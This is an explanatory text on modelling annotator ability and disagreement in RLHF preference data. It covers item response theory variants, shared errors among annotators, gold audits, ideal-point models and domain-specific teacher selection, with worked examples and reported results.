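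The project can leave a near-tie alone, send a specialist question to a specialist, and rewrite or drop an unclear one. Accuracy by ability group helps to identify the specialist questions, because experts are more accurate than others only on those. It doesn't separate near-ties from unclear questions, since everyone's accuracy falls towards 50% on both. Asking the same people again might, because someone facing a near-tie may change their mind, while someone who has settled on one reading of an unclear request will probably repeat their choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a similar spectrum, from choices that express a stable preference to choices people make without having any preference.

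*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows how a large human panel can separate ambiguous items from hard ones. Nine language models judged the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and 100 people had labelled each pair. All nine models were wrong about 51 pairs. For 22 of these, fewer than half of the people chose any one label, so the pairs were probably ambiguous. For the other 29, at least half of the people chose a label that every model missed.

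### Multiplicative and additive difficulty

GLAD multiplies ability by easiness, whereas the Rasch model subtracts difficulty from ability. This table shows the chance of a correct answer for annotators who are right 90% and 60% of the time on a medium item. The easy, medium and hard items have easiness values of 2, 1 and 0.25 in GLAD, and difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 in the Rasch model.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
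|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD, stronger annotator | 99% | 90% | 63% |
| GLAD, weaker annotator | 69% | 60% | 53% |
| Rasch, stronger annotator | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| Rasch, weaker annotator | 92% | 60% | 17% |

As difficulty rises, GLAD pushes everyone's accuracy towards 50%, which suits near-ties and unclear questions, while the Rasch model pushes it towards 0%, which suits questions with a tempting wrong answer. On easy items, GLAD oddly raises the weaker annotator's accuracy only to 69%, although nearly anyone can see that a page of gibberish is worse than a sensible reply.

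The choice of model also affects who wins a vote. GLAD multiplies all the weights on an item by the same number, so if the stronger annotator outvotes two weaker ones, that holds at every level of difficulty, and only the confidence changes. In the Rasch model, each annotator's weight is θ_j − b_i. On an item of difficulty −2, the weights are 4.20 for the stronger annotator and 2.41 for each of the others, so the two weaker ones together outvote the stronger one. On an item of difficulty 1, a weaker annotator's weight is −0.59. That annotator is more likely to be wrong than right, so their vote for response 2 counts as evidence for response 1.

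Wullschleger and colleagues prefer the additive form because it keeps the usual meanings of the parameters. In GLAD, an item's difficulty changes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, which is normally what discrimination measures. In *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* (Bachrach, Minka and colleagues, 2012), ability minus difficulty determines whether a person knows the answer. A person who doesn't know it picks at random, which sets a floor on the chance of success, as a guessing parameter does.

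### The missing key as a set of signs

The two-parameter model shows what an answer key adds to the data. Let z_i be +1 if response 1 is better in comparison i and −1 if response 2 is. The probability that annotator j chooses response 1, whether or not that is correct, is:

P(j chooses response 1) = σ(z_i a_i (θ_j − b_i))

The discrimination a_i is positive, so we can merge z_i and a_i into one number that may have either sign. If it is positive, abler annotators are more likely to choose response 1. If it is negative, they are more likely to choose response 2. The unknown answer key is therefore the set of signs of the discriminations, and an analyst can estimate it by fitting the model to the raw choices and allowing negative values. (As with β and the rewards, reversing everything at once gives an equally good fit, so the analyst also has to assume which end of the ability scale is the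 top.)

An item's estimated discrimination can have the correct sign even when most annotators choose the worse response. If 20 stronger and 80 weaker annotators judged the hard Rasch item in the table, about 11 of the stronger ones and 13 or 14 of the weaker ones would choose the better response, so it would lose by about three to one. But the stronger group would choose it more often (55% versus 17%), which gives the discrimination the correct sign. This works only if other comparisons have already shown which annotators are stronger.

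### How well the estimates match those based on a key

Wullschleger and colleagues tested this approach on six datasets for which experts had confirmed the true labels. They fitted each model with and without the true labels and compared the results. The two sets of ability estimates were strongly correlated on every dataset except CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs with only three labels per image. Its annotators also had similar accuracies, which makes them hard to rank. Difficulty estimates matched less closely and less consistently than ability estimates. Discrimination was harder to recover than difficulty, and the guessing parameter was the hardest.

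This ordering is encouraging for anyone mainly interested in the annotators. Annotators in these datasets typically labelled dozens or hundreds of items each, while most items had three to ten labels, so there was far more evidence about each annotator than about each item.

They also measured how well each method recovered the true labels. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false positives and misses.

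| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per item | Majority vote | Best IRT variant | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 20 | 5.0 | 0.8115 | 0.8458 | 0.8429 |
| Music genres | 44 | 4.2 | 0.6935 | 0.7956 | 0.7979 |
| Textual entailment | 164 | 10.0 | 0.9167 | 0.9305 | 0.9291 |
| Film review sentiment | 203 | 5.6 | 0.8891 | 0.9184 | 0.9175 |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 2,571 | 51.4 | 0.9925 | 0.9928 | 0.9929 |
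| CIFAR-10N photographs | 747 | 3.0 | 0.9116 | 0.9151 | 0.9117 |

IRT models scored highest on four of the six datasets, but never by more than 0.004. The gain over majority vote was much larger on some datasets, reaching 0.10 for music genres, so most of the benefit comes from weighting annotators by ability and little from the choice of model. With 51 labels per image, weighting also made almost no difference. All six tasks have answers that experts can confirm, which is not true of every preference comparison.

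In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) tested whether each model described the data. They used each fitted model to simulate new ratings and checked whether these looked like the real ones. They also tested how well each model predicted ratings left out of the fit. In one dataset, five dentists looked for tooth decay in about 4,000 X-rays, and in the other, nearly 200 online workers judged whether one sentence implied another.

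The Dawid–Skene model failed the first check. It predicted too many items with a middling number of positive votes because it ignores differences in difficulty between items in the same category. The best predictions on both datasets came from a two-parameter model that also gave each rater separate accuracies for positive and negative items. Adding a guessing parameter didn't help. None of the models reproduced every feature of the online workers' ratings, which were sparser and noisier than the dentists'.

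The result about difficulty probably carries over to preference data, but the result about separate accuracies may not. Separate accuracies can account for a dentist who is too quick to see decay, but "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels. Han and colleagues recommend a single accuracy per rater when the categories have no natural order, and give a preference between two brands as an example.

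They also built in a constraint against adversarial raters, who are wrong more often than right. Write α_sens and α_spec for the log-odds that a rater is right about positive and negative items. The constraint is:

α_sens = −α_spec + ln(1 + e^η)

The last term is positive for any value of η, so the two log-odds must add up to more than zero. This means a rater must be more likely to say "yes" when the true answer is yes than when it is no. A rater who is right about 40% of positive items and 60% of negative ones says "yes" 40% of the time in either case, so their log-odds add up to exactly zero, which is the boundary.

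The constraint rules out the solution in which every label is reversed. Han and colleagues justify it by arguing that raters who do worse than chance are unrealistic in typical crowdsourcing. It applies to a rater's accuracy on an item of average difficulty, so an ordinary rater can still fall below 50% on a hard one. But it excludes a rater like Stella, who rewards length.

### When annotators share a mistake

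All these methods assume that, given the true answer and the item's difficulty, annotators make mistakes independently. If they share a mistake, their agreement is wrongly counted as evidence that they know the answer.

Suppose ten annotators judge 100 comparisons about medicine, and eight of them believe the same myth. Those eight get all 30 comparisons affected by the myth wrong, and nobody makes any other mistakes. The true accuracies are 70% for the eight and 100% for the other two. Without an answer key, the procedure starts from the majority vote and finds that the eight match it every time and the two match it 70% of the time. Reweighting makes things worse because it gives the eight more weight. The final accuracy estimates are 100% for the eight and 70% for the two, the reverse of the true values.

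The error does show up in how often people agree. Two people who are independently right 70% of the time should agree on 58% of the comparisons, but the two dissenters agree on all of them. Batchelder and Romney propose a check that can detect such patterns by testing whether a single competence per person accounts for nearly all the agreement between pairs. When they split their 41 students into ten groups of four, leaving one out, two groups failed the check, and the same two fitted the model badly by another test. We can learn from a failed check that something is wrong, but not which camp is right. If the myth affected all 100 comparisons, the agreement rates would no longer reveal the error, because a model that allows negative ability would fit the two camps perfectly by treating the dissenters as always wrong.

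Adding annotators doesn't solve the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability of a situation where each member is more likely to be wrong than right. A large enough group still reaches the truth when shared influences only add noise, though it needs more votes, but adding votes doesn't help when those influences push members' accuracy below 50%.

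The clearest measurements come from AI models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability, did about as well as a plain majority vote. It scored 70.7%, 77.6%, 89.5% and 92.7% on four datasets, compared with 72.0%, 77.7%, 88.7% and 92.7% for the majority vote.

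Human annotators have more varied backgrounds than language models, so their mistakes may overlap less. A project can measure the overlap if it has true answers for some items. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, compares the real accuracy of three-person majority votes with the accuracy they would have if the members' errors were independent. With independent errors, three people who are each right 80% of the time would reach about 90% by majority vote. If they reach only 82%, they share many of their mistakes.

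Annotators with valid minority views look exactly like the two dissenters, and Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability estimates may be biased against them.

### Gold items and expert audits

One remedy is to model the dependence between annotators. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a case with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when it is given each judge's true accuracy, because it counts the two related votes as separate evidence. Adding terms for the dependence corrects this. But in the medical example, it would at best reduce the eight believers to one vote and the two dissenters to another, which leaves a tie.

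Outside evidence is needed to break the tie. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise concludes that estimates based on agreement can't replace true labels for measuring shared error. In GLAD, the analyst can fix the labels of gold items and estimate the rest, and Whitehill and colleagues expect this to improve the other estimates. Bachrach and colleagues make the same point about their own model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement with the designers' gold labels as one way to validate annotations, a method that assumes the comparison has a right answer.

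A few gold items may not be enough. Suppose experts supply the correct answers to five of the 30 comparisons that the myth affects. The eight are now marked wrong on those five, so the best fit gives them an accuracy of 95% and the dissenters 75%. The eight still outvote the dissenters by a wide margin on the other 25. The gold answers correct five labels but barely change the estimates, because the model treats the 25 false agreements as further evidence of ability.

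Estimating accuracy from the gold items alone works better. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) uses a small set of expert labels to estimate each labeller's accuracy, then combines the labellers' votes on everything else. If a large random sample of gold comparisons showed that the eight were right 70% of the time and the two 99%, the total weights would be 6.8 and 9.2, and the dissenters would win. This method requires enough gold items to estimate each person's accuracy separately.

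In *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations*, Meir, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) need only a small number of expert audits. Working with data from Meta, they calculate how often each worker agrees with the others and use the audits to convert agreement into accuracy. They prove that, under their assumptions, the relation is a straight line, so the audits only have to determine its slope and intercept for the whole pool. Their main assumption is that good workers resemble each other and poor ones don't. In the medical example, the eight agree with their colleagues 93% of the time and the two only 73%, but the two are more accurate. The audits would therefore give a negative slope, which would show that the assumption fails there.

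Which comparisons a project audits matters as much as how many. Comparisons on which the same few people repeatedly dissent together are good candidates, since an expert's answer shows which group to believe. But if all ten annotators believed the myth, there would be no dissent to follow up, so the project should also audit some randomly chosen comparisons, including those on which everyone agrees.

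## When a preference can be wrong

An expert audit can settle a disagreement only if there is something for the expert to be right about. Treating annotators as test takers assumes that there always is. The argument has three premises:

1. One of the two responses is better.
2. The annotator tries to report which one it is.
3. An annotator who picks the other response has made an error.

If all three hold, ability describes how well a person avoids such errors. Otherwise, the estimation procedure still assigns every annotator an "ability", but the number measures something else.

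### A drug dose, a code fix and a condolence letter

Suppose one response gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult as 4 grams and another gives it as 8. The first is better, because taking 8 grams a day could destroy someone's liver. An annotator who tries to pick the accurate response and picks the second has made an error. But an annotator may not be trying to pick the accurate response. If the instructions ask only which response the annotator prefers, someone may choose the friendlier one without checking the number.

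Longer medical answers differ in more than accuracy. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers by AMIE, a medical AI system, with the case authors' answers, without knowing which was which. Consultants, the most senior group, preferred AMIE's answer in 36% of pairs, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%. The doctors also scored both answers on five criteria, and AMIE did better on all of them. They judged its treatments appropriate 82% of the time, against 54% for the case authors, yet preferred its answer in only 53% of pairs. Their choices probably depended on something besides the five criteria, so senior and junior doctors could have chosen differently because seniors noticed flaws that juniors missed, because their tastes differed, or both.

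Two code patches are easy to compare if only one fixes the bug. If both work, one maintainer may prefer the smallest change and another a cleaner rewrite. The project's conventions may determine which patch is better, but an excellent programmer who has never seen them could choose wrongly.

Neither a warm, personal condolence letter nor a brief, formal one is better for every reader. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared ratings of 200 conversations by experts, crowdworkers and language models. The crowdworkers' average ratings matched the experts' less well than the experts matched each other. Yet there was some evidence that crowdworkers came closer than experts to how much empathy the people seeking support had felt. The crowdworkers look less able than the experts if the experts' ratings are the answer key, but they might look more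 able if the key is how the recipients felt.

| | Drug dose | Code fix | Condolence letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one response better? | Yes | Yes, if only one works | Only for a given reader or house style |
| Does the annotator try to report it? | If the question is about accuracy | If the question is about function | Often reports a personal reaction |
| Is the other choice an error? | Yes | For function yes, for style not always | Only if the task is to predict someone else's reaction |

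Much preference data resembles the letter more than the dose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one pair. The most frequent were:

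| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Error in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors in a response are the only cause of disagreement that annotators can clearly be right or wrong about, and even then two people may both see the error and differ on how much it matters. Length was the most common cause, so a rater like Stella, who rewards length, may be expressing a taste. These figures don't show how often annotators are wrong, because a mistake that everyone makes causes no disagreement.

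### Three roles for annotators

Whether a choice can be wrong also depends on what the developer wants from annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** annotators stand in for the system's designers and try to choose as the designers would.
- **Evidence:** annotators supply information about a fact, or about what a community believes or prefers.
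- **Authority:** annotators decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public. Their choices count because of who they are, as votes do.

Ability has a meaning only in some of these roles:

| Role | When a choice is wrong | What ability would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have chosen differently | Skill at predicting the designers |
| Evidence about facts | The facts favour the other response | Knowledge of the subject |
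| Evidence about a community, as an observer of it | The community would choose differently | Skill at predicting the community |
| Evidence about a community, as a member of it | The annotator misreports their own view | Nothing beyond care in answering |
| Authority | Never, within reasonable limits | Nothing |

The InstructGPT project mostly used the extension model, in which annotators stand in for the researchers. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they marked applicants down for agreeing with their labels less than 75% of the time. That test makes sense for choosing stand-ins, but in a representative sample of the public it would remove people for giving the differing opinions the sample is meant to capture. Coyne therefore advises against checking annotators by gold labels or mutual agreement when they act as authorities or as a sample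 of public opinion.

Coyne treats a medication dose as a matter of evidence about facts. He assigns tone mainly to extension, because it has no objectively correct answer and the designers have property rights in their product. On that view, an annotator can be good or bad at judging condolence letters only in the sense of matching the developer's house style, and it would be misleading to call that ability skill at consoling people.

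Vague instructions can lead some annotators to apply a given standard and others to apply their own. The InstructGPT contractors had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose standard of harm they should apply. If one annotator follows company policy and another follows their conscience, they are answering different questions, even though a single ability scale compares their answers directly.

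*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much instructions can affect agreement between annotators. Three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group reported whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and their agreement was low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20). The second group applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78, while the third had only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15. Detailed guidelines in effect create an answer key, so an analyst can measure how well people apply them. Röttger and colleagues point out that when a project invites personal views, disagreement can't measure annotators' performance.

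### The same equation with a position in place of a skill

Political scientists fit almost the same equation as the two-parameter model to votes in a legislature. They call it an ideal-point model, and Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, give the derivation. A legislator has a position θ on a line from left to right. A yes vote supports a policy at position ζ and a no vote supports one at ψ. The legislator values each option by its closeness:

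value of yes = −(θ − ζ)² + random error

value of no = −(θ − ψ)² + random error

Subtracting one from the other cancels θ², so the difference changes in a straight line with θ. If the errors are normally distributed, the result can be written as:

P(yes) = Φ(a(θ − m))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic function. The midpoint between the two policies is m = (ζ + ψ)/2, and a = 2(ζ − ψ)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the errors. The midpoint replaces difficulty, and a replaces discrimination. But θ is now an opinion, so a higher value is no better than a lower one.

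Condolence letters fit this model well. Suppose they lie on a scale from reserved to effusive, with the formal draft at −1 and the warm draft at 1, and s is 4. An annotator whose taste lies at 1 chooses the warm draft 84% of the time, and one at −1 chooses it 16% of the time. If s were 1, both annotators would be almost perfectly consistent and would almost always disagree with each other.

The methods for estimating ability without an answer key would work on these choices just as they do on choices about drug doses. The signs of the discriminations would show which letter in each pair was warmer, and the analyst would read those signs as the answer key and the annotators' tastes as their abilities. The choices alone don't show whether the annotators differ in taste or ability, so the analyst has to decide from the content of the task. *PAL* (2024) applies the ideal-point reading to reward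 models by treating a difference in reward as a proxy for a difference in distance from what a person wants.

Estimates of legislators' ideological positions can also be wrong when legislators vote for reasons other than ideology. The standard method ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the most progressive members of Congress, as more conservative than 69% of House Democrats because she sometimes voted against her party in protest. Seo and colleagues correct this by adding a term for each vote that is zero unless the vote departs sharply from the legislator's pattern. An annotator who dislikes both responses may likewise choose between them for a reason that the scale doesn't measure.

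In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults whether each of 56 social media posts was hate speech, with seven posts about each of eight social groups. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each group, which gave every participant eight scores. Because they assumed no true labels, they renamed the ability parameter "tendency", meaning a person's inclination to label posts as hateful. They note that an item's difficulty can be read as how controversial it is.

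This was the right choice for these posts, which the researchers picked because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. They did use correct answers elsewhere in the study. Participants had to pass a check that included two plainly hateful posts and one harmless one, and 371 of the original 1,228 failed to meet the study's conditions. So the same task can include both items that test understanding and items that reveal a point of view.

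### When the same person answers differently

Skill and position models both assume that a person's answers reflect something stable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100. They paired similar prompts rated by the same annotator and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

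The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of observations. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

Some people in PRISM rated the same exchange more than once. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings by their likely cause. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, where the person has no real opinion but answers anyway, and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. Four seemed to result from confusion about the task, and one from a genuine but unsettled view. These counts cover only ratings that changed, so they don't show that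 most ratings are non-attitudes.

An ability model would treat all four causes as error. Suppose an annotator picks response 1 over response 2 in 75% of repeated trials. If only response 1 states the right dose, the annotator is wrong a quarter of the time. If the responses are condolence letters, the same 75% may accurately record a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that interpretation for some constructed preferences, but argue that non-attitudes and reactions to wording need different treatment. A developer could not use a more flexible noise model alone to decide whether to discard an answer, rewrite the question or keep the answer as a preference.

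In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Part of this difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

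Working conditions could also change a person's answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. If a fraction f of judgments come from people in that state, and it raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, the average rate of choosing that response rises by fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. More annotators would not remove this shift, because it changes the average.

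The proposed audit would test finished models on 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases, with at least five responses sampled per prompt. Researchers would measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and how often it redirects them to other help. If the hypothesis is right, the comforting style should be strongest on distressing prompts and near its usual level on neutral ones.

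There is no direct evidence yet that this happens in preference data. The audit can't provide it, because a developer could also have trained for that style on purpose. In the planned pilot, GPT-4o rather than human annotators judged the newly generated comparisons used for preference tuning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a causal test needs data on individual raters or controlled experiments, such as comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. These experiments could include comparisons with known answers, which would show whether stress lowers raters' accuracy or only changes their taste.

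### Minority views and ability weights

Weighting annotators by estimated ability can suppress valid minority views. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested a harsher practice, removing the annotators with the lowest reliability scores. They used two datasets that included known spammers, meaning people who had failed separate quality checks. In one, 123 people judged the safety of 350 items. In the other, 207 online workers answered 16 questions about their experience of online work.

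Three scores were tested for filtering out spammers: average agreement with other annotators, a worker-quality score called CrowdTruth, and the competence estimate from MACE, a model that assumes each annotator either gives the true label or answers by habit. All three often removed honest dissenters instead. On the worker survey, none classified spammers more accurately than removing nobody did. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators gave the best results. Beyond that, the average labels moved away from those of the honest annotators.

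One reason is that the recognisable spammers tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always answers "no" agrees with the majority whenever "no" is the usual answer, so a score based on agreement can rank them above a thoughtful dissenter. The worker survey is an extreme case, since people's reports of their own experience have no shared correct answer. But the safety judgments are close to what many RLHF projects collect, and the filters removed dissenters there too.

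One reply is to use ability weights only where someone can check the answer. A project could weight annotators by medical knowledge when they judge a dose and count everyone equally when they judge tone. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions like these, with different annotators and instructions for each. This avoids treating differences of taste as errors, but it requires more annotation, and the developer still has to decide how much each quality should count when one response is more accurate and the other is kinder.

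Another reply is to estimate values and skill separately. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each item a true label for each group of annotators, instead of a single one for everybody. An annotator gives their own group's label with a probability that represents their competence, and otherwise answers according to a personal habit. A member of a minority who reliably reports the minority's view can therefore have high competence.

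Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. Its competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulation followed the model's own assumptions, including that everyone in a group has the same true opinion, so the advantage would probably be smaller on real data. The analyst also has to know or infer which group each annotator belongs to.

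Giving each group its own true label is also wrong for some questions. If most members of a group believe a myth about a drug, NUTMEG can record the myth as that group's true label and rate the members who believe it as highly competent. A project could avoid this by allowing only one true label for each question about doses and several for each question about letters, but it would again have to sort the questions first.

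Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add context to posts, separates viewpoint from quality without naming groups in advance. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes it under its original name, sets out a model of this form:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

The constant μ is the overall average, i_u is the leniency of rater u, and i_n is the helpfulness of note n. The product f_u f_n is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. Support from like-minded raters therefore mostly raises the viewpoint term, and a note needs support from raters with different viewpoints to get a high i_n. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that the model now covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. The model penalises helpfulness terms five times as heavily as viewpoint terms, so another favourable rating from a like-minded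 rater can lower a note's helpfulness score.

This protects notes from one-sided voting, but i_u measures a rater's leniency, and the equation has no term for the rater's skill. Notes that people across viewpoints rate as helpful can still be inaccurate, since people on both sides may believe the same falsehood.

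## Separate abilities for domains named in advance

Adding a single skill term for each rater would help, but it would average that person's ability over everything they judge. The simplest remedy is to name the domains in advance and estimate a separate ability for each rater in each domain.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) brought this idea into RLHF. They argued that how far to trust an answer depends on who gave it and how well that person knows the relevant part of the task. An earlier summarisation project had already produced such specialists by training some evaluators on Reddit posts and others on CNN articles. Daniels-Koch and Freedman wanted to know how much a standard algorithm loses by ignoring these differences.

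### Four simulated specialists

Four simulated teachers each had a rationality parameter β that depended on the comparison. Each teacher was most reliable at one point in the range of situations the learner could meet. β was 1 at that point and fell along a bell curve with distance from it. The four points were evenly spaced across the range. No teacher could compare two video clips well if they came from distant parts of the range.

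The learner, an algorithm called PEBBLE, used the teachers' choices to learn two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The scores below are final rewards averaged over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Who answered, and which clips | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, clips the reward model was unsure about | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
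| Most expert teacher, clips the reward model was unsure about | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert teacher, similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert teacher, a mix of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The walking result is convincing, but the balancing result is weaker because the 360-point gap is barely larger than the standard deviations and there were only five runs. Choosing similar clips avoided comparisons that no teacher could judge, but it hurt performance on balancing, possibly because many comparisons between similar clips taught the learner little.

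A real project would probably gain less. The simulation gave the learner each teacher's β, which can't be read directly from people, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their first attempts to infer expertise suggested it would be hard. The random-teacher condition also had two disadvantages. Many questions went to teachers who couldn't answer them, and the reward model then weighted all the answers equally. A developer who already has the answers can fix only the second problem, by weighting the answers differently, and the experiment didn't test that.

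### A rationality parameter for each teacher and topic

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) replaced the bell curves with a list of topics. They set out three models, each a special case of the next. In these models, j is the teacher and k is the topic of the prompt.

| Model | P(response 1 preferred) | Rationality parameters for 20 teachers and 5 topics |
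|---|---|---|
| I | σ(r1 − r2) | none |
| II | σ(β_j (r1 − r2)) | 20 |
| III | σ(β_jk (r1 − r2)) | 100 |

Model I is the standard reward model. Model II gives each teacher one rationality parameter, as Barnett and colleagues did, and Model III gives each teacher a separate parameter for each topic.

Suppose a teacher has a β of 2 on code and 0.2 on medicine. When the better response scores one point higher, this teacher picks it 88% of the time on code and 55% of the time on medicine. Model II, fitted to equal numbers of code and medical comparisons, would estimate a single β of about 0.9 and predict 72% for each domain, so it would give too much weight to the teacher's medical choices and too little to the code choices.

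Model III resembles the simplest kind of multidimensional IRT, in which each person has several abilities and each item draws on exactly one of them. The analyst has to decide which one. For example, a request for a program that calculates drug doses must count as either code or medicine, although judging it well requires knowledge of both. Like the model of Freedman and colleagues, Model III assumes that all teachers want the same thing.

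### Choosing the comparison and the teacher together

Liu and colleagues use Model III to decide which comparison to ask about and whom to ask. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the learner has to estimate the weights. It records how much it knows about them in a table called the Fisher information matrix. Suppose the features of the two responses differ by the vector z. An answer from a teacher with rationality β then adds this amount to the matrix:

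β² p(1 − p) z zᵀ

Here p is the learner's current estimate of the chance that the teacher picks response 1. The determinant of the matrix is a single number that grows as the range of plausible weights shrinks. A D-optimal design is one that makes this determinant as large as possible. The algorithm works towards it one question at a time:

1. For every available comparison and every teacher, it calculates what the determinant would be after an answer.
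2. It puts the comparison with the highest result to the corresponding teacher.
3. It re-estimates the weights using the answer, and starts again.

Suppose there are two weights, one for how well code handles errors and one for how clearly medical advice states its risks. The learner currently estimates both at 1. Earlier answers have supplied 8 units of information about the code weight and 2 about the medical weight, so the determinant is 8 × 2 = 16. The next question can compare two code responses that differ by 2 in error handling, or two medical responses that differ by 1 in how clearly they state risks. Either question can go to a programmer or a nurse.

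| Comparison | Teacher | β | Chance of picking the better response | Determinant after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Programmer | 3 | 99.8% | 16.2 |
| Code | Nurse | 0.5 | 73% | 16.4 |
| Medicine | Programmer | 0.5 | 62% | 16.5 |
| Medicine | Nurse | 2 | 88% | 19.4 |

The nurse's answer about medicine would add 2² × 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.42, to the 2 units for the medical weight and raise the determinant to 8 × 2.42, or 19.4. The algorithm therefore asks the nurse about medicine.

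The two code rows are more surprising, because the learner would learn more from the nurse's answer than from the programmer's. The learner already expects the programmer to choose the first response, so that answer adds almost no information. Barnett and colleagues had found by simulation that the most rational teacher isn't always the most informative, and Liu and colleagues prove it. For any single comparison, the formula peaks when β times the reward lead is about 2.4, so the most informative teacher picks the better response about 92% of the time.

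They conclude that a project should ask non-lawyers some of its legal questions. That follows only if non-lawyers' mistakes are random and become less frequent as the difference in quality between answers grows. Non-lawyers who are drawn to a confident but wrong answer would push the reward in the wrong direction, and the algorithm would treat their answers as informative.

### Results with simulated teachers

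The simulation had 20 teachers and five types of context, and the learner chose 1,000 of 10,000 candidate comparisons. Each teacher had a separate β for each type of context, drawn at random between 0 and 2. The reward had five weights, and the table shows the average distance between the estimated weights and the true ones.

| What the algorithm chose | Error |
|---|---|
| Comparisons and teachers | 1.25 |
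| Comparisons only | 1.48 |
| Teachers only | 2.16 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 |

Most of the gain came from letting the algorithm choose comparisons. Letting it choose teachers as well reduced the error by only another 0.23. The errors were also large in absolute terms. Estimating every weight as zero would have given an error of 1.12, though that estimate would have been useless for ranking responses.

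The learner knew the teachers' abilities from the start, as in the work of Daniels-Koch and Freedman. Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in these abilities by adding a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each β while the algorithm was choosing what to ask. Performance remained stable. But the errors always made teachers look better than they were, and the true values were never negative, so the test doesn't cover a teacher who is reliably wrong on some topic.

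### The PRISM experiment

For a test on human judgments, Liu and colleagues used PRISM, whose participants scored responses from several language models. They took the first turn of each conversation and treated the higher-scored response as the preferred one. This gave 42,306 comparisons, of which they used four fifths for training. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, giving 308 combinations. They then estimated the β values together with the reward, fixing one topic's value at 1 in every group. They treated the β values as known while the algorithm selected 5,000 comparisons to learn from.

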